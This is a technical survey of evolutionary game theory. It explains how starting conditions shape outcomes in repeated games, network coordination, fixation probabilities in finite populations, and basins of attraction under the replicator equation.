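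Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, simulate a related model with 1,600 players on a square grid or a small-world network (a grid-like network with some random long-distance links). Players copy neighbours based on payoff and reputation, and a player's reputation rises when many neighbours cooperate. The starting mix of the two games had little effect on the final level of cooperation. Zhang and colleagues still decline to call the model insensitive to the starting games, because the outcome does depend on them if the game never changes.

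The small differences are expected. When mutual cooperation leads to the better game and anything else to the worse one, the next game depends only on what the two players just did, so the starting games directly affect payoffs only in the first round. The simulations also started with about half the players cooperating and with equal reputations, so they provide little evidence about other starts. Reputation could matter more than the games, because it accumulates without limit and differences in reputation enter the copying rule directly. It belongs in the state of this model, along with the strategies and games. Insensitivity to the starting games does not imply a single outcome, since in one setting on the grid 938 of 1,000 runs ended with everyone cooperating and 62 with everyone defecting.

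### First moves in repeated games

In many evolutionary models, the payoffs come from a game that each pair plays repeatedly. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player scores 3 per round if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The rule of copying the partner's last move, as in tit for tat, doesn't specify the first move, so there are three possible patterns of play between two players who follow it. If both start by cooperating, they keep cooperating and average 3 per round. If both start by defecting, they keep defecting and average 1. If they start differently, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5.

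Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyses repeated play in which moves depend only on the last round as a Markov chain with four states, one for each combination of moves in that round. When two tit-for-tat players meet, the chain has three closed classes, and it stays in whichever one the first moves put it in. These classes are mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and alternation between the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Akin calls a chain with one closed class convergent. This chain is not convergent, and its long-run average payoffs depend on the first moves. The population model therefore depends on them too, because tit for tat has no single payoff against itself.

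The first move can change what kind of evolutionary game the population plays. Suppose some players use tit for tat, the rest always defect, and each pair plays ten rounds. If tit-for-tat players open with cooperation, two of them score 30 each, while one who meets a defector scores 9 and the defector scores 14. Two defectors score 10 each. This is a stag hunt in which tit for tat spreads if more than 1 in 17 players (5.9%) use it. If tit-for-tat players open with defection instead, every player scores 10 against every opponent, so under the replicator equation every mixture stays as it is. Akin avoids this ambiguity by using "plan" for the way a player responds and "strategy" for a plan together with a first move. A model that allows both openings should count them as two strategies.

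Small errors make the chain convergent. Suppose that in each round after the first, each tit-for-tat player makes the opposite of the intended move with probability e. Each column of Akin's transition matrix then adds up to one, as each row does, so in the long run each of the four combinations of moves occurs a quarter of the time. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round for any first moves and any e strictly between 0 and 1.

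The size of e determines how quickly the first moves lose their influence. With an error rate of 1%, the average payoffs per round are:

| First moves | No errors | 10 rounds | 1,000 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2.95 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| One of each (average of the two players) | 2.5 | 2.46 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.13 | 2.19 | 2.25 |

After ten rounds, the first moves still account for nearly all of the difference in payoffs, so a model with short encounters must include them even if players make mistakes. Reporting long-run averages assumes that encounters last much longer than the typical gap between errors.

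Errors stop the first moves from affecting the payoffs, but the outcome can still depend on the starting frequencies. Suppose encounters are endless and all players, including those who always defect, err 1% of the time. Tit for tat then averages 2.25 against itself and 1.020 against defectors, while defectors average 1.069 against tit for tat and 1.030 among themselves. Each strategy is the better reply to itself, so tit for tat spreads only if its share starts above about 0.8%. Without errors, and with tit-for-tat players who open by cooperating, the same endless game has no threshold.

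Other plans recover from errors. Akin calls a plan generous if it sometimes cooperates after the partner has defected. One example is a forgiving version of tit for tat that cooperates with probability g after the partner defects. With these payoffs, if g is positive but no more than 1/3, Akin's results imply that mutual cooperation is the only closed class and that no partner can average more than 3 against the plan. If g is 0.1, two such players need ten rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation after a round in which only one of them cooperated. With 1% errors, they average about 2.91 in the long run, compared with 2.25 for strict tit for tat.

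Even when players choose at random, however, a chain may not be convergent. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation and 0.6 after mutual defection, but repeat their own last move after a split. Eventually one cooperates while the other defects, and they repeat those moves forever, with the cooperator getting 0 and the defector 5 each round. Akin identifies this as an exception among zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. For most pairs of these strategies, the long-run payoffs don't depend on the first moves.

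### Groups that keep their own convention

In a network, players meet only their neighbours, so the arrangement of the strategies matters as well as their frequencies. Suppose that the 20 stag hunt players live in two villages of ten. Each hunter is paired with one hunter in the other village, and hunts with that partner and the nine others in their own village. Hunters revise one at a time and choose the best response to their ten neighbours, which is stag if at least eight of them hunt stag.

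Two populations can both start with ten stag hunters, and so have the same starting state in a model that records only frequencies, but end up differently. In the first population, all ten live in one village. Each has nine stag-hunting neighbours out of ten and earns 3.6 from stag, so they keep hunting stag. Each hunter in the other village has one stag-hunting neighbour and would earn 0.4 from stag, so everyone there keeps hunting hare. The population stays at 50% stag hunters for ever. In the second population, each village has five stag hunters. Nobody has more than six stag-hunting neighbours, and everybody ends up hunting hare.

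Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, gives a general condition for a group to keep its convention. A group is p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside the group. If a convention is a best response whenever at least a share q of a player's neighbours follow it, it can survive in any q-cohesive group, even if everyone outside does something else (assuming that ties go in its favour). For stag hunting, q is 3/4. For hare hunting, it is 1/4, so much less cohesive groups can preserve it. Each village is 0.9-cohesive, so each can keep either convention, and the two-village model has four absorbing states.

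This asymmetry appears on an endless square grid where each hunter has four neighbours. A finite group of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters always disappears, because at least one member has no more than two neighbours inside the group, and the group keeps losing members at its corners. Four hare hunters in a square block survive among stag hunters, because each has two neighbours in the block and would earn only 2 from hunting stag. Any stag hunter next to the block has three stag-hunting neighbours and earns 3 from either choice. The block therefore stays as it is if indifferent hunters keep their present strategy, but hare hunting spreads over the whole grid if they choose hare.

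Morris studies when a convention can spread in this way from a finite group to everyone in an infinite population. Each network has a contagion threshold, the largest q for which this can happen. The threshold is 1/2 on a line with two neighbours each, 1/4 on the square grid with four neighbours, and 3/8 if diagonal neighbours count as well. No network has a threshold above 1/2. Hare hunting therefore spreads on the line and on the grid with eight neighbours, and is a borderline case on the grid with four.

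Hare hunting does not spread if the population consists of tight-knit regions. Morris considers regions of m players who all interact with one another and with one player in each of the two neighbouring regions, and finds a threshold of 1/(m + 1). With regions of eight, this is 1/9, far below the 1/4 that hare hunting needs. A single region of stag hunters can also persist when everyone else hunts hare, because seven of each member's nine neighbours are in the same region.

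These results assume best response without mistakes. Under other rules, a cohesive group may fail to keep its convention, or may spread it. Suppose hunters in the two villages copy their highest-earning neighbour, and one village starts with all stag and the other with all hare. Each hare hunter earns 3 and has a partner in the other village who earns 3.6, so he switches to stag. He then earns 0.4, but his partner now earns 4 and is still his highest-earning neighbour, so he doesn't switch back. Eventually both villages hunt stag.

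### How hard it is to compute outcomes on a network

A network with 100 players and two strategies has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible arrangements, far too many to list. Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, show that there is probably no shortcut that works in general. They place a single newcomer of type A at a random position in a population of type B and ask whether A has any chance of taking over, and what that chance is to within a small error. A has a chance exactly when some sequence of possible moves leads from one A player to all A.

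In the basic model, each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from playing all its neighbours. In each step, a player reproduces with probability proportional to this sum, or does not reproduce if the sum is zero or negative. The offspring replaces a neighbour. The graph that determines who plays with whom may differ from the graph that determines who can replace whom.

The results use standard classes of problems, grouped by how hard they are to solve. P contains problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows at most as a power of the input size. NP contains problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly, and #P contains the problems of counting such solutions. PSPACE contains problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows at most as a power of the input size, though it may need far more time. A problem is hard for a class if it is at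 least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

| Model | Can A take over at all? | With what probability? |
|---|---|---|
| One graph for play and replacement | NP-hard, in PSPACE | #P-hard, in PSPACE |
| Two different graphs | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two different graphs, reproduction rate exponential in payoff | in P | PSPACE-complete |
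| Reproduction rates that don't depend on neighbours | in P | in PSPACE, with no useful lower bound known |
| Everyone meets everyone | in P | in P |

*The complexity of evolutionary games on graphs* (Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Nowak, 2015) covers separately the case in which residents never reproduce. In that case the two questions are NP-complete and #P-complete respectively, and remain hard even if the two graphs are the same.

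In the basic model, it is hard to determine whether A can take over, because payoffs can make some moves impossible. For example, let A players lose 1 for each A neighbour and gain 1 for each B neighbour, while B players always earn 0. On a ring of 20 players, a lone A has one offspring, after which both A players earn 0 and nobody can reproduce, so the population stays at two A players. Two A players who start side by side also stay at two, but two who start far apart become four, even though the starting frequency is 10% in both cases. If reproduction rates are always positive, as in the exponential version, the population cannot get stuck in this way. A can then take over whenever the graph is connected, which is easy to check, but the probability that it does so is still hard to compute.

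These worst-case results imply that no fast method works for every graph unless the complexity classes coincide, but particular graphs can be easy. Symmetry helps most. In the two-village model, a hunter's prospects depend only on his own strategy, his partner's strategy and the number of stag hunters in his village, so the state only needs to record how many of the ten partnerships are stag–stag, stag–hare, hare–stag and hare–hare. This gives 286 states instead of 1,048,576, few enough for a program to find every closed class exactly.

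## Calculating how likely each outcome is from each start

Once you have listed the closed classes, you can calculate the chance of ending in each one from every starting state. For any finite chain, this means solving one set of linear equations. If there are two strategies and one player revises at a time, you can use a formula short enough for a spreadsheet.

### The general method

Put the transient states first and merge each closed class into a single exit state. The upper rows of the transition matrix M then consist of two blocks. Q holds the probabilities of moves between transient states, and R holds the probabilities of moves from a transient state into each closed class. The entry of Qᵗ in row i and column j is the chance that a population starting in i is in j after t steps, still outside every closed class. Adding these up over all t gives the expected number of steps that the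 population spends in j:

F = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Each step spent in j carries the chance in row j of R of moving into a given class. The product FR therefore contains the probability of ending in each class from each start. The row sums of F give the expected number of steps before the population enters a closed class.

In Kehagias's ten-state chain, the outcome is uncertain from only two starts: two C players with one T player, and one C player with two T players. From either state, the population stays the same with probability 1/2, moves to the other state with probability 1/3, and moves to the nearer uniform population with probability 1/6. So Q has the rows (1/2, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/2), and F has the rows (3.6, 2.4) and (2.4, 3.6). Multiplying F by 1/6 shows that the strategy with two players wins 60% of the time and the other wins 40%. Each row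 of F sums to 6, so this takes six steps on average. If the two strategies spread by pure chance, the majority would win two times in three. The majority does worse here because the rule breaks ties between strategies rather than between players, which helps the rarer strategy.

For a large model, it is better to solve for the chances directly than to compute the inverse. Let h be the chance of ending in a chosen class from each state. At each transient state, h equals its expected value one step later. It equals 1 inside the chosen class and 0 inside the others. Lindner and Hellmann (2018) give this method in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* for any target set, including one with many states. With 100 players, four strategies and one player revising at a time, each equation has at most 13 terms, whereas the inverse would have about 31 billion entries.

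### The formula for two strategies

Suppose j of N players use strategy A, and each step changes j by at most one. Let T⁺ⱼ be the probability of a step up and T⁻ⱼ the probability of a step down. The fixation probability φⱼ is the chance that A takes over the whole population from j players, so φ₀ = 0 and φ_N = 1. Traulsen and Hauert start from the same averaging condition as above,

φⱼ = T⁻ⱼ φⱼ₋₁ + (1 − T⁻ⱼ − T⁺ⱼ) φⱼ + T⁺ⱼ φⱼ₊₁,

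and rearrange it to

φⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ = γⱼ (φⱼ − φⱼ₋₁), with γⱼ = T⁻ⱼ / T⁺ⱼ.

Each additional A player at the start thus raises the chance of takeover by γⱼ times as much as the one before. Let qₖ be the product γ₁γ₂…γₖ, with q₀ = 1. The increases from j = 0 to j = N must add up to one, which gives

φᵢ = (q₀ + q₁ + … + qᵢ₋₁) / (q₀ + q₁ + … + q_N₋₁).

Steps that change nothing drop out, because only the ratio of downward to upward steps counts.

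In the stag hunt with 20 players and no self-play, when j players hunt stag, a stag hunter earns Dⱼ = 4(j − 1)/19 − 3 = (4j − 61)/19 more than a hare hunter. A stag hunter is as likely to consider copying a hare hunter as a hare hunter is to consider copying a stag hunter, so the copying rule gives γⱼ = e^(−Dⱼ). Adding the exponents from j = 1 to k gives qₖ = e^(k(59 − 2k)/19). Selection strength w multiplies this exponent by w. The table shows the chance that everyone ends up hunting stag.

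| Stag hunters at the start | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.600 | 0.411 | 0.067 | under 0.001 |
| 14 | 0.700 | 0.559 | 0.285 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 0.750 | 0.637 | 0.460 | 0.261 |
| 16 | 0.800 | 0.715 | 0.645 | 0.965 |
| 18 | 0.900 | 0.866 | 0.911 | over 0.999 |
| 19 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.972 | over 0.999 |

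When payoffs have no influence (w = 0), every γⱼ is 1 and the formula reduces to the straight line i/N, so the odds depend on the start even though the game plays no part. As selection gets stronger, the line becomes a steep S-curve. At w = 1, the chance when starting from 15 stag hunters is a little under one half because hunters do not play against themselves, which moves the balance point from 15 to 15.25.

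The last column matters when comparing papers. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use the same copying rule but add up each player's payoffs over all opponents instead of averaging them. Multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the selection strength by that factor (*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, 2008). With 20 players, a strength of 1 on summed payoffs therefore equals a strength of 19 on averaged ones. Two papers can both report "selection strength 1" for this hunt but give chances of 64% and 96% from the same 16 stag hunters.

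### Larger populations

At a fixed selection strength, the curve becomes steeper as the population grows. These are the chances for the stag hunt at w = 1:

| Share hunting stag at the start | 20 players | 100 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.00002% | practically 0 |
| 60% | 6.7% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 70% | 29% | 15% | 0.07% |
| 75% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| 80% | 64% | 83% | 99.9% |
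| 90% | 91% | 99.8% | practically 100% |

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco replace the sums in the formula with integrals, which turns the curve for a coordination game (one where each strategy does best among its own kind) into part of a normal distribution. For the stag hunt, this distribution is centred at (3N + 1)/4 players and has a standard deviation of ½√((N − 1)/w). As a share of the population, the width of the uncertain zone around the threshold is therefore proportional to 1/√(wN). If selection weakens in proportion to 1/N as the population grows, wN stays constant and the curve never becomes a step.

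Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, study the Moran process, in which one individual at a time reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random individual. In two-player coordination games, if selection weakens more slowly than 1/N as the population size N grows, a strategy's fixation probability approaches 0 when its starting frequency is below the threshold of the replicator equation, 1 when it is above, and 1/2 when it is at the threshold.

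Computing the formula directly can cause overflow when the population is large. With 1,000 hunters, the largest qₖ is about e¹¹²⁵, but the largest double-precision number is about e⁷⁰⁹. Subtracting the largest exponent from every exponent before exponentiating avoids the overflow and leaves the ratio unchanged.

### The one-third law and its hidden start

By a well-known rule, selection favours a strategy if its threshold lies below one third. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues derived it in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) for a single mutant playing A among N − 1 users of B. They say that selection favours A replacing B if the mutant's chance of taking over is higher than 1/N, its chance without selection.

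When w is very small, qₖ is roughly 1 − w(D₁ + … + Dₖ), where Dⱼ is now A's payoff advantage when j players use A. Each Dⱼ appears in N − j of the terms in the denominator of φ₁, so

φ₁ ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × the sum of (N − j)Dⱼ over j from 1 to N − 1.

The sign depends on a weighted average of the payoff advantage Dⱼ, in which state j has weight N − j. The average of j under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Because Dⱼ changes linearly with j, its weighted average equals its value at j = (N + 1)/3. A single A mutant therefore has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant if A earns more than B when about a third of the population uses A. In a coordination game, this happens when the frequency above which A earns more than B is below one third.

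Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) explain the weights in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*. Starting from one mutant, the number of A players changes from j an average of 2(N − j)/N times, so most changes happen while A is still rare. Averaged over these changes, a player's opponents use B twice as often as A. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), the one-third law holds for pairwise copying rules in general, if a linear approximation in the selection strength is accurate.

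The one-third cutoff changes with the starting frequency. Traulsen and Hauert also give the weak-selection formula for i players at the start. In a large population where a share y initially uses A, the formula implies that selection raises A's chance above the neutral value y if A's threshold is below (1 + y)/3. This cutoff is 1/3 for a single mutant, 1/2 for a 50–50 start, and close to 2/3 if nearly everyone already uses A. Selection therefore lowers the chance of a strategy with a threshold of 40% if it starts as a single mutant, but raises it from any start above 20%. Stag hunting has a threshold of 75%, so selection doesn't favor it from any start, which is why every entry in the w = 0.1 column is below the neutral one.

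The law also requires wN to be small. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that as wN grows, the threshold must be lower for a single mutant's chance of taking over to exceed 1/N. Nowak and colleagues note that at any fixed selection strength, if B earns more than A against B, a lone A player's chance of taking over approaches zero as the population grows.

Even when selection favours a mutant, the mutant usually fails. In the ten-round game between tit for tat and unconditional defection, the threshold is 5.9%, far below one third. With 100 players and w = 0.1, a lone tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 4.4%, more than four times the 1% expected under neutral drift. The probability rises to 39% with seven initial tit-for-tat players and to about 95% with twenty.

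### How long fixation takes

Starting from 15 stag hunters out of 20 at w = 1, the population takes 131 updates on average to become uniform, or between six and seven per individual. It would take 409 on average if payoffs had no influence.

Antal and Scheuring (2006) showed in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that when a single A player does take over, the process takes as long on average as when a single B player does, whatever the payoffs. In the 20-player stag hunt, both takeovers take 222 updates on average, although the lone hare hunter succeeds more than a billion times as often as the lone stag hunter. The times are equal because each successful path in one direction, run backwards, is a successful path of the same length in the other. Reversal multiplies the probability of every path by the same factor, so the lengths of successful paths have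 the same distribution in both directions.

Antal and Scheuring find that, for large N, the fixation time from a single mutant grows like N ln N in coordination games, like N² without selection, and exponentially in games with a stable mixture. For example, suppose 20 of the foragers who choose between a rich and a poor patch use the stag hunters' copying rule, again with w = 1. The uniform populations are then the only closed classes, so the even mixture is only temporary, even though the replicator equation sends every start to it.

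To leave the mixture, the population has to move a long way against selection. Each step towards the edge multiplies the odds by another factor below one, and the number of steps is proportional to N. Starting from an even split, 20 foragers take about 6,000 updates on average to all end up at one patch, and 100 foragers take about 6 × 10¹².

The population first moves to the mixture, so its start usually has little effect on the final outcome. All foragers end up at the rich patch with probability 69% if 5 start there, 71% if 10 do and 73% if 15 do. These probabilities exceed 50% because the balance point is at 10.5. Only starts near the edges give very different results, such as 43% when a single forager starts at the rich patch. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco found a similar pattern in a 20-player game whose mixture has slightly fewer cooperators than defectors. Cooperation took over with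 a probability of about 15% from any start between 25% and 75% cooperators. Doubling the selection strength lowered this to about 2%.

Chalub and Souza show that, in two-player games with a stable mixture, such a plateau persists in very large populations only if the mixture is exactly half and half. Otherwise the strategy that is more common in the mixture almost always takes over eventually, though far too slowly to matter in practice.

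For such models it's more useful to ask where the population will be after a realistic time. Lindner and Hellmann stop the process with a small probability ε at each step, so it runs for about 1/ε steps on average. The chances of it stopping in a set A, one for each starting state, form the vector h that solves (I − (1 − ε)M)h = ε1_A, where 1_A is 1 for states in A and 0 elsewhere. With 100 foragers and a horizon of a million updates, nearly all the probability lies around the even mixture.

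### One start reported as the outcome

Many papers calculate fixation probability only from a single mutant. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) defines "fixation probability" that way. Su and colleagues also use single mutants to test whether selection favours cooperation, and *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments* uses a single mutant for all its results on switching between coexistence and coordination games. This makes sense if new strategies arise by rare mutation, because each one then begins with a single individual. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* uses these single-mutant probabilities to construct a chain of moves between uniform populations.

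The probability that a lone mutant takes over does not predict the outcome for a population that starts out mixed. In the 20-player stag hunt, a population that starts with 18 stag hunters ends up all hunting stag 91% of the time, even though a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and a lone hare hunter with probability 2.8%.

The single-mutant figure can also make a strategy that wins from almost every start look like a failure. Suppose A always earns more than B, but only slightly more when A is rare. Antal and Scheuring show that in a large population under the Moran process, a single A player takes over with probability 1 − d/b, where b is A's payoff against B and d is B's payoff against itself. If b is 1.1 and d is 1, this probability is 9%. The fixation formula gives ten A players a 61% chance of taking over and fifty a 99% chance.

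Starting every simulation with equal shares causes a similar error. When 10 of 20 hunters start as stag hunters, hare hunting wins 99.2% of the time. With 100 hunters, stag hunting wins from an even split in about two of every ten million runs, so a study with a thousand runs would almost certainly miss that outcome. For the 20 foragers, an even split does represent most starts quite well, but finding this out requires calculating the probabilities from the other starts.

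The sums that give φ₁ also give φᵢ for every other start, so calculating the whole curve takes little extra work. *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs* (2026) derives φᵢ for every starting number of mutants in a well-mixed population, then treats the single mutant as a special case. If there is no room for the whole curve, three numbers summarise a coordination game well: the smallest starts from which a strategy wins at least 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. For stag hunting at w = 1, these are 12, 16 and 19 in a population of 20, and 725, 751 and 777 in a population of 1,000.

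## Locating the attractors and basin boundaries of a large population

When a very large population follows a deterministic rule such as the replicator equation, the analyst needs to map the attractors and the boundaries between their basins. An attractor's basin is the set of starting frequencies that lead to it. To make the map, the analyst finds the rest points, tests which of them attract, looks for attractors that are not single points, and traces the boundaries.

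A three-strategy game from Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, illustrates most of this. The table gives the payoff to the row strategy.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 |

### Finding the rest points

A rest point is a state that the equation leaves unchanged. Under the replicator equation, this happens when all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. You can find the rest points by taking each possible set of strategies, setting their payoffs equal, and keeping the solution if every share is positive. With n strategies there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets to try, or 7 for three strategies and 15 for four. Each set has at most one rest point, unless the payoffs satisfy an exact equality that produces a line of them (a later section covers such continua).

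Zeeman's game has six rest points. In three of them, everyone plays the same strategy. A mix of A and C is at rest when 80% play A, and a mix of B and C is at rest when 62.5% play B. A mix of only A and B is never at rest, because A always earns more. The only rest point with all three strategies present has one third of the population playing each.

### Testing each rest point

The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian matrix is how much the rate of change of share i rises per unit increase in share j. At a rest point, the real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues are the growth rates of small disturbances. If all of them are negative, the population returns after any small push, so the point is an attractor. If any is positive, some pushes grow. If the largest is zero, the test is inconclusive. A complex pair of eigenvalues means that the population spirals.

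Hofbauer and Sigmund note that, in the replicator equation, each strategy absent from a rest point contributes one eigenvalue, equal to its payoff there minus the population's average payoff. This is the strategy's growth rate while it is rare. If two strategies are present, with shares x and 1 − x, the remaining eigenvalue is x(1 − x)(a − b − c + d), where a, b, c and d are the payoffs defined earlier for two-strategy games.

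| Rest point (shares of A, B, C) | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0, 0 | −3 and −1 | attractor |
| 0, 100%, 0 | 6 and 3 | source (repels in every direction) |
| 0, 0, 100% | −4 and 5 | saddle (attracts in one direction, repels in another) |
| 80%, 0, 20% | 0.8 and −0.6 | saddle |
| 0, 62.5%, 37.5% | −1.875 and 0.375 | saddle |
| one third each | −0.33 ± 0.47i | attractor, approached in a spiral |

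The last row needs the full calculation. With the shares of A and B as coordinates, the Jacobian at the centre has rows (17/9, 22/9) and (−19/9, −23/9). Its trace is −2/3 and its determinant is 1/3, so its eigenvalues solve λ² + (2/3)λ + 1/3 = 0. A disturbed population circles the centre about once every 13 units of time, and after one turn the disturbance is about 1% of its original size.

The all-A population is a strict equilibrium, meaning that A is the only best reply to itself. Strict equilibria always attract under the replicator equation. When nearly everyone plays A, nearly all opponents do too, so each rival strategy earns less than A and its share shrinks. Every rival is absent at the rest point and would earn less than the average there, so all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are negative. Hofbauer and Sigmund extend the result to best-response dynamics and to every imitation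 rule under which better-paid strategies always grow faster.

If two or more columns of the payoff table have a diagonal entry larger than every other entry in the column, the game has at least two strict equilibria and the outcome depends on the starting frequencies. This quick check can miss attractors. In Zeeman's game only column A passes, yet there is a second attractor at the centre.

### Attractors that are not points

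With three strategies, random pairing and the replicator equation, the search for attractors only needs to cover rest points and the edges of the triangle. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that such games have no isolated cycles, though in special cases closed paths can fill the interior. With four strategies, isolated cycles can occur, as can chaotic attractors like the one described earlier.

An attractor can also lie along the edges of the state space. Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, study populations that each choose between two strategies and earn payoffs from meetings within their own population and with the others. With two populations, the state is a point in a square, where x is the share of population 1 using its first strategy and y the same for population 2. One of their examples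 is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1.56x − 2.21y + 0.33),
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2.23x + 0.69y − 1.47).

All four corners are saddles, and the only other rest point, near x = y = 0.50, is unstable, so no rest point is an attractor. Paths wind outwards and follow the edges of the square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back. This loop of saddles and connecting paths is called a heteroclinic cycle. It attracts nearby paths if the product of the rates at which paths approach the corners is larger than the product of the rates at which they leave. Here the products are about 7.6 and 0.06, so the cycle attracts nearby paths.

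This kind of attractor can easily mislead someone running a simulation. Because the ratio of the two products is about 120, each lap eventually takes about 120 times as long as the one before, and the population spends nearly all of it close to a corner. A simulation that stops near a corner seems to have found a stable uniform outcome, and two runs from different starts may stop at different corners although both follow the same cycle. Comparing time averages works for many chaotic paths but may not help here, since Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the averages need not converge when paths approach the boundary.

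Any cycle in a system with two variables must surround a rest point, and that rest point cannot be a lone saddle. *Adaptive Topographies and Equilibrium Selection in an Evolutionary Game* (Osinga and Marshall, 2015) uses this fact to rule out cycles in a model whose only interior rest point is a saddle.

With more variables there is no general method, but a particular game may have enough structure to prove that paths settle down. Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, study a game in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the partner. The population contains unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and tit-for-tat players who open with either move. Ramazi and Cao track two ratios between strategy shares and divide the state space into four regions. Within each region, each ratio only rises or only falls.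 They use this to prove that every path ends at a rest point, whatever the payoffs, which excludes cycles and chaos. For some payoffs, the rest point a path reaches still depends on the starting frequencies.

### Tracing the boundary between basins

In two dimensions, a saddle attracts along one line and repels along another. The starting points that lead exactly to the saddle form a curve called its stable manifold. Populations that start slightly off this curve come close to the saddle and then leave in opposite directions, depending on which side they started. If the two directions lead to different attractors, the curve is a separatrix.

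Hirsch, Wu and Chiang (1988), in *Stability regions of nonlinear autonomous dynamical systems*, prove that the boundary of a basin consists of the stable manifolds of the unstable rest points and cycles on it. The result requires that no eigenvalue at these points has a zero real part, that stable and unstable manifolds intersect transversally, and that every path on the boundary tends to one of the points or cycles. Almost all systems meet the first two conditions, but the third must be checked for each system.

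In practice, tracing the boundary takes two short computations at each saddle:

1. Take a tiny step from the saddle in each direction along the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue and run the equation forwards. This shows which attractors lie on either side.
2. Take a tiny step along the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue and run the equation backwards in time. The path traced out is the boundary.

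The first computation needs a small change for the replicator equation because an absent strategy stays absent. A path that leaves a saddle along an edge can therefore end at another saddle, which violates the condition of Hirsch and colleagues on how manifolds meet. In Zeeman's game, a step from the A–C saddle towards C leads to the all-C population, which is also a saddle. Adding a trace of B shows where interior populations go. B spreads when nearly everyone plays C, and the population then spirals to the centre.

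The boundary in this game is the stable manifold of the A–C saddle, as Zeeman proves with a function that increases along every path. Running the equation backwards from the saddle gives a curve that ends at the all-B corner. Some points on it are:

| Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 65% | 13% | 22% |
| 51% | 27% | 22% |
| 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 21% | 59% | 20% |
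| 7% | 80% | 13% |

Populations with more A and less C than the points on this curve end up all A, and those on the other side reach the even mixture. The curve is far from straight. A and C are about equally common on it when B makes up 59% of the population, whereas A would be four times as common as C all along a straight line from the saddle to the all-B corner. Users of B make it easier for A to win, since A earns 6 against them.

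The starting share of A therefore doesn't predict the outcome by itself. A population that starts with 40% A, 45% B and 15% C ends up all A, while one that starts with 70% A, 2% B and 28% C ends up at the mixture. Zeeman also interprets the model as a mixture of three chemicals, where the order of adding them can determine whether all three persist or only one.

*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* considers a game in which people may cooperate, defect or stay out. For a range of penalties, a single path, the separatrix, divides the starting frequencies that lead to cooperation from those that lead to nonparticipation.

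With four strategies, the state space is three-dimensional and the basin boundary is a surface, so one backward run is not enough. Many backward runs, started from points on a small circle around the saddle in the plane of its stable directions, trace out the surface.

### When the boundary is a cycle

A second example from Song and colleagues shows why the search for cycles should include unstable ones. Its equations are

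dx/dt = x(1 − x)(−2.19x − 6.56y + 2.59),
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(0.58x + 0.71y − 0.42).

The pure state (0, 1) is stable because both of its eigenvalues are negative (−3.97 and −0.29). The mixed state at about x = 0.42, y = 0.25 is also stable, with eigenvalues −0.20 ± 0.25i. The starting frequencies determine whether each population settles on a single strategy or both keep a mixture.

Only one saddle, at x = 0, y = 0.60, has a stable manifold that enters the interior. This curve does not separate two basins, because paths on both sides of it end at (0, 1). Paths near the saddle leave along the left edge. Those that go up reach (0, 1) directly, and those that go down reach it after travelling round the other three edges.

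We can find the true boundary by tracing this curve backwards in time. It must approach something, but there is no source, and paths leave the other saddles only along the edges, which lead to (0, 1). The only remaining possibility is a cycle around the mixed state. This cycle is unstable and encloses the mixed state's basin, so a population that starts inside it spirals in to the mixture. The rest points and their eigenvalues are enough to identify both attractors, but not to locate this boundary.

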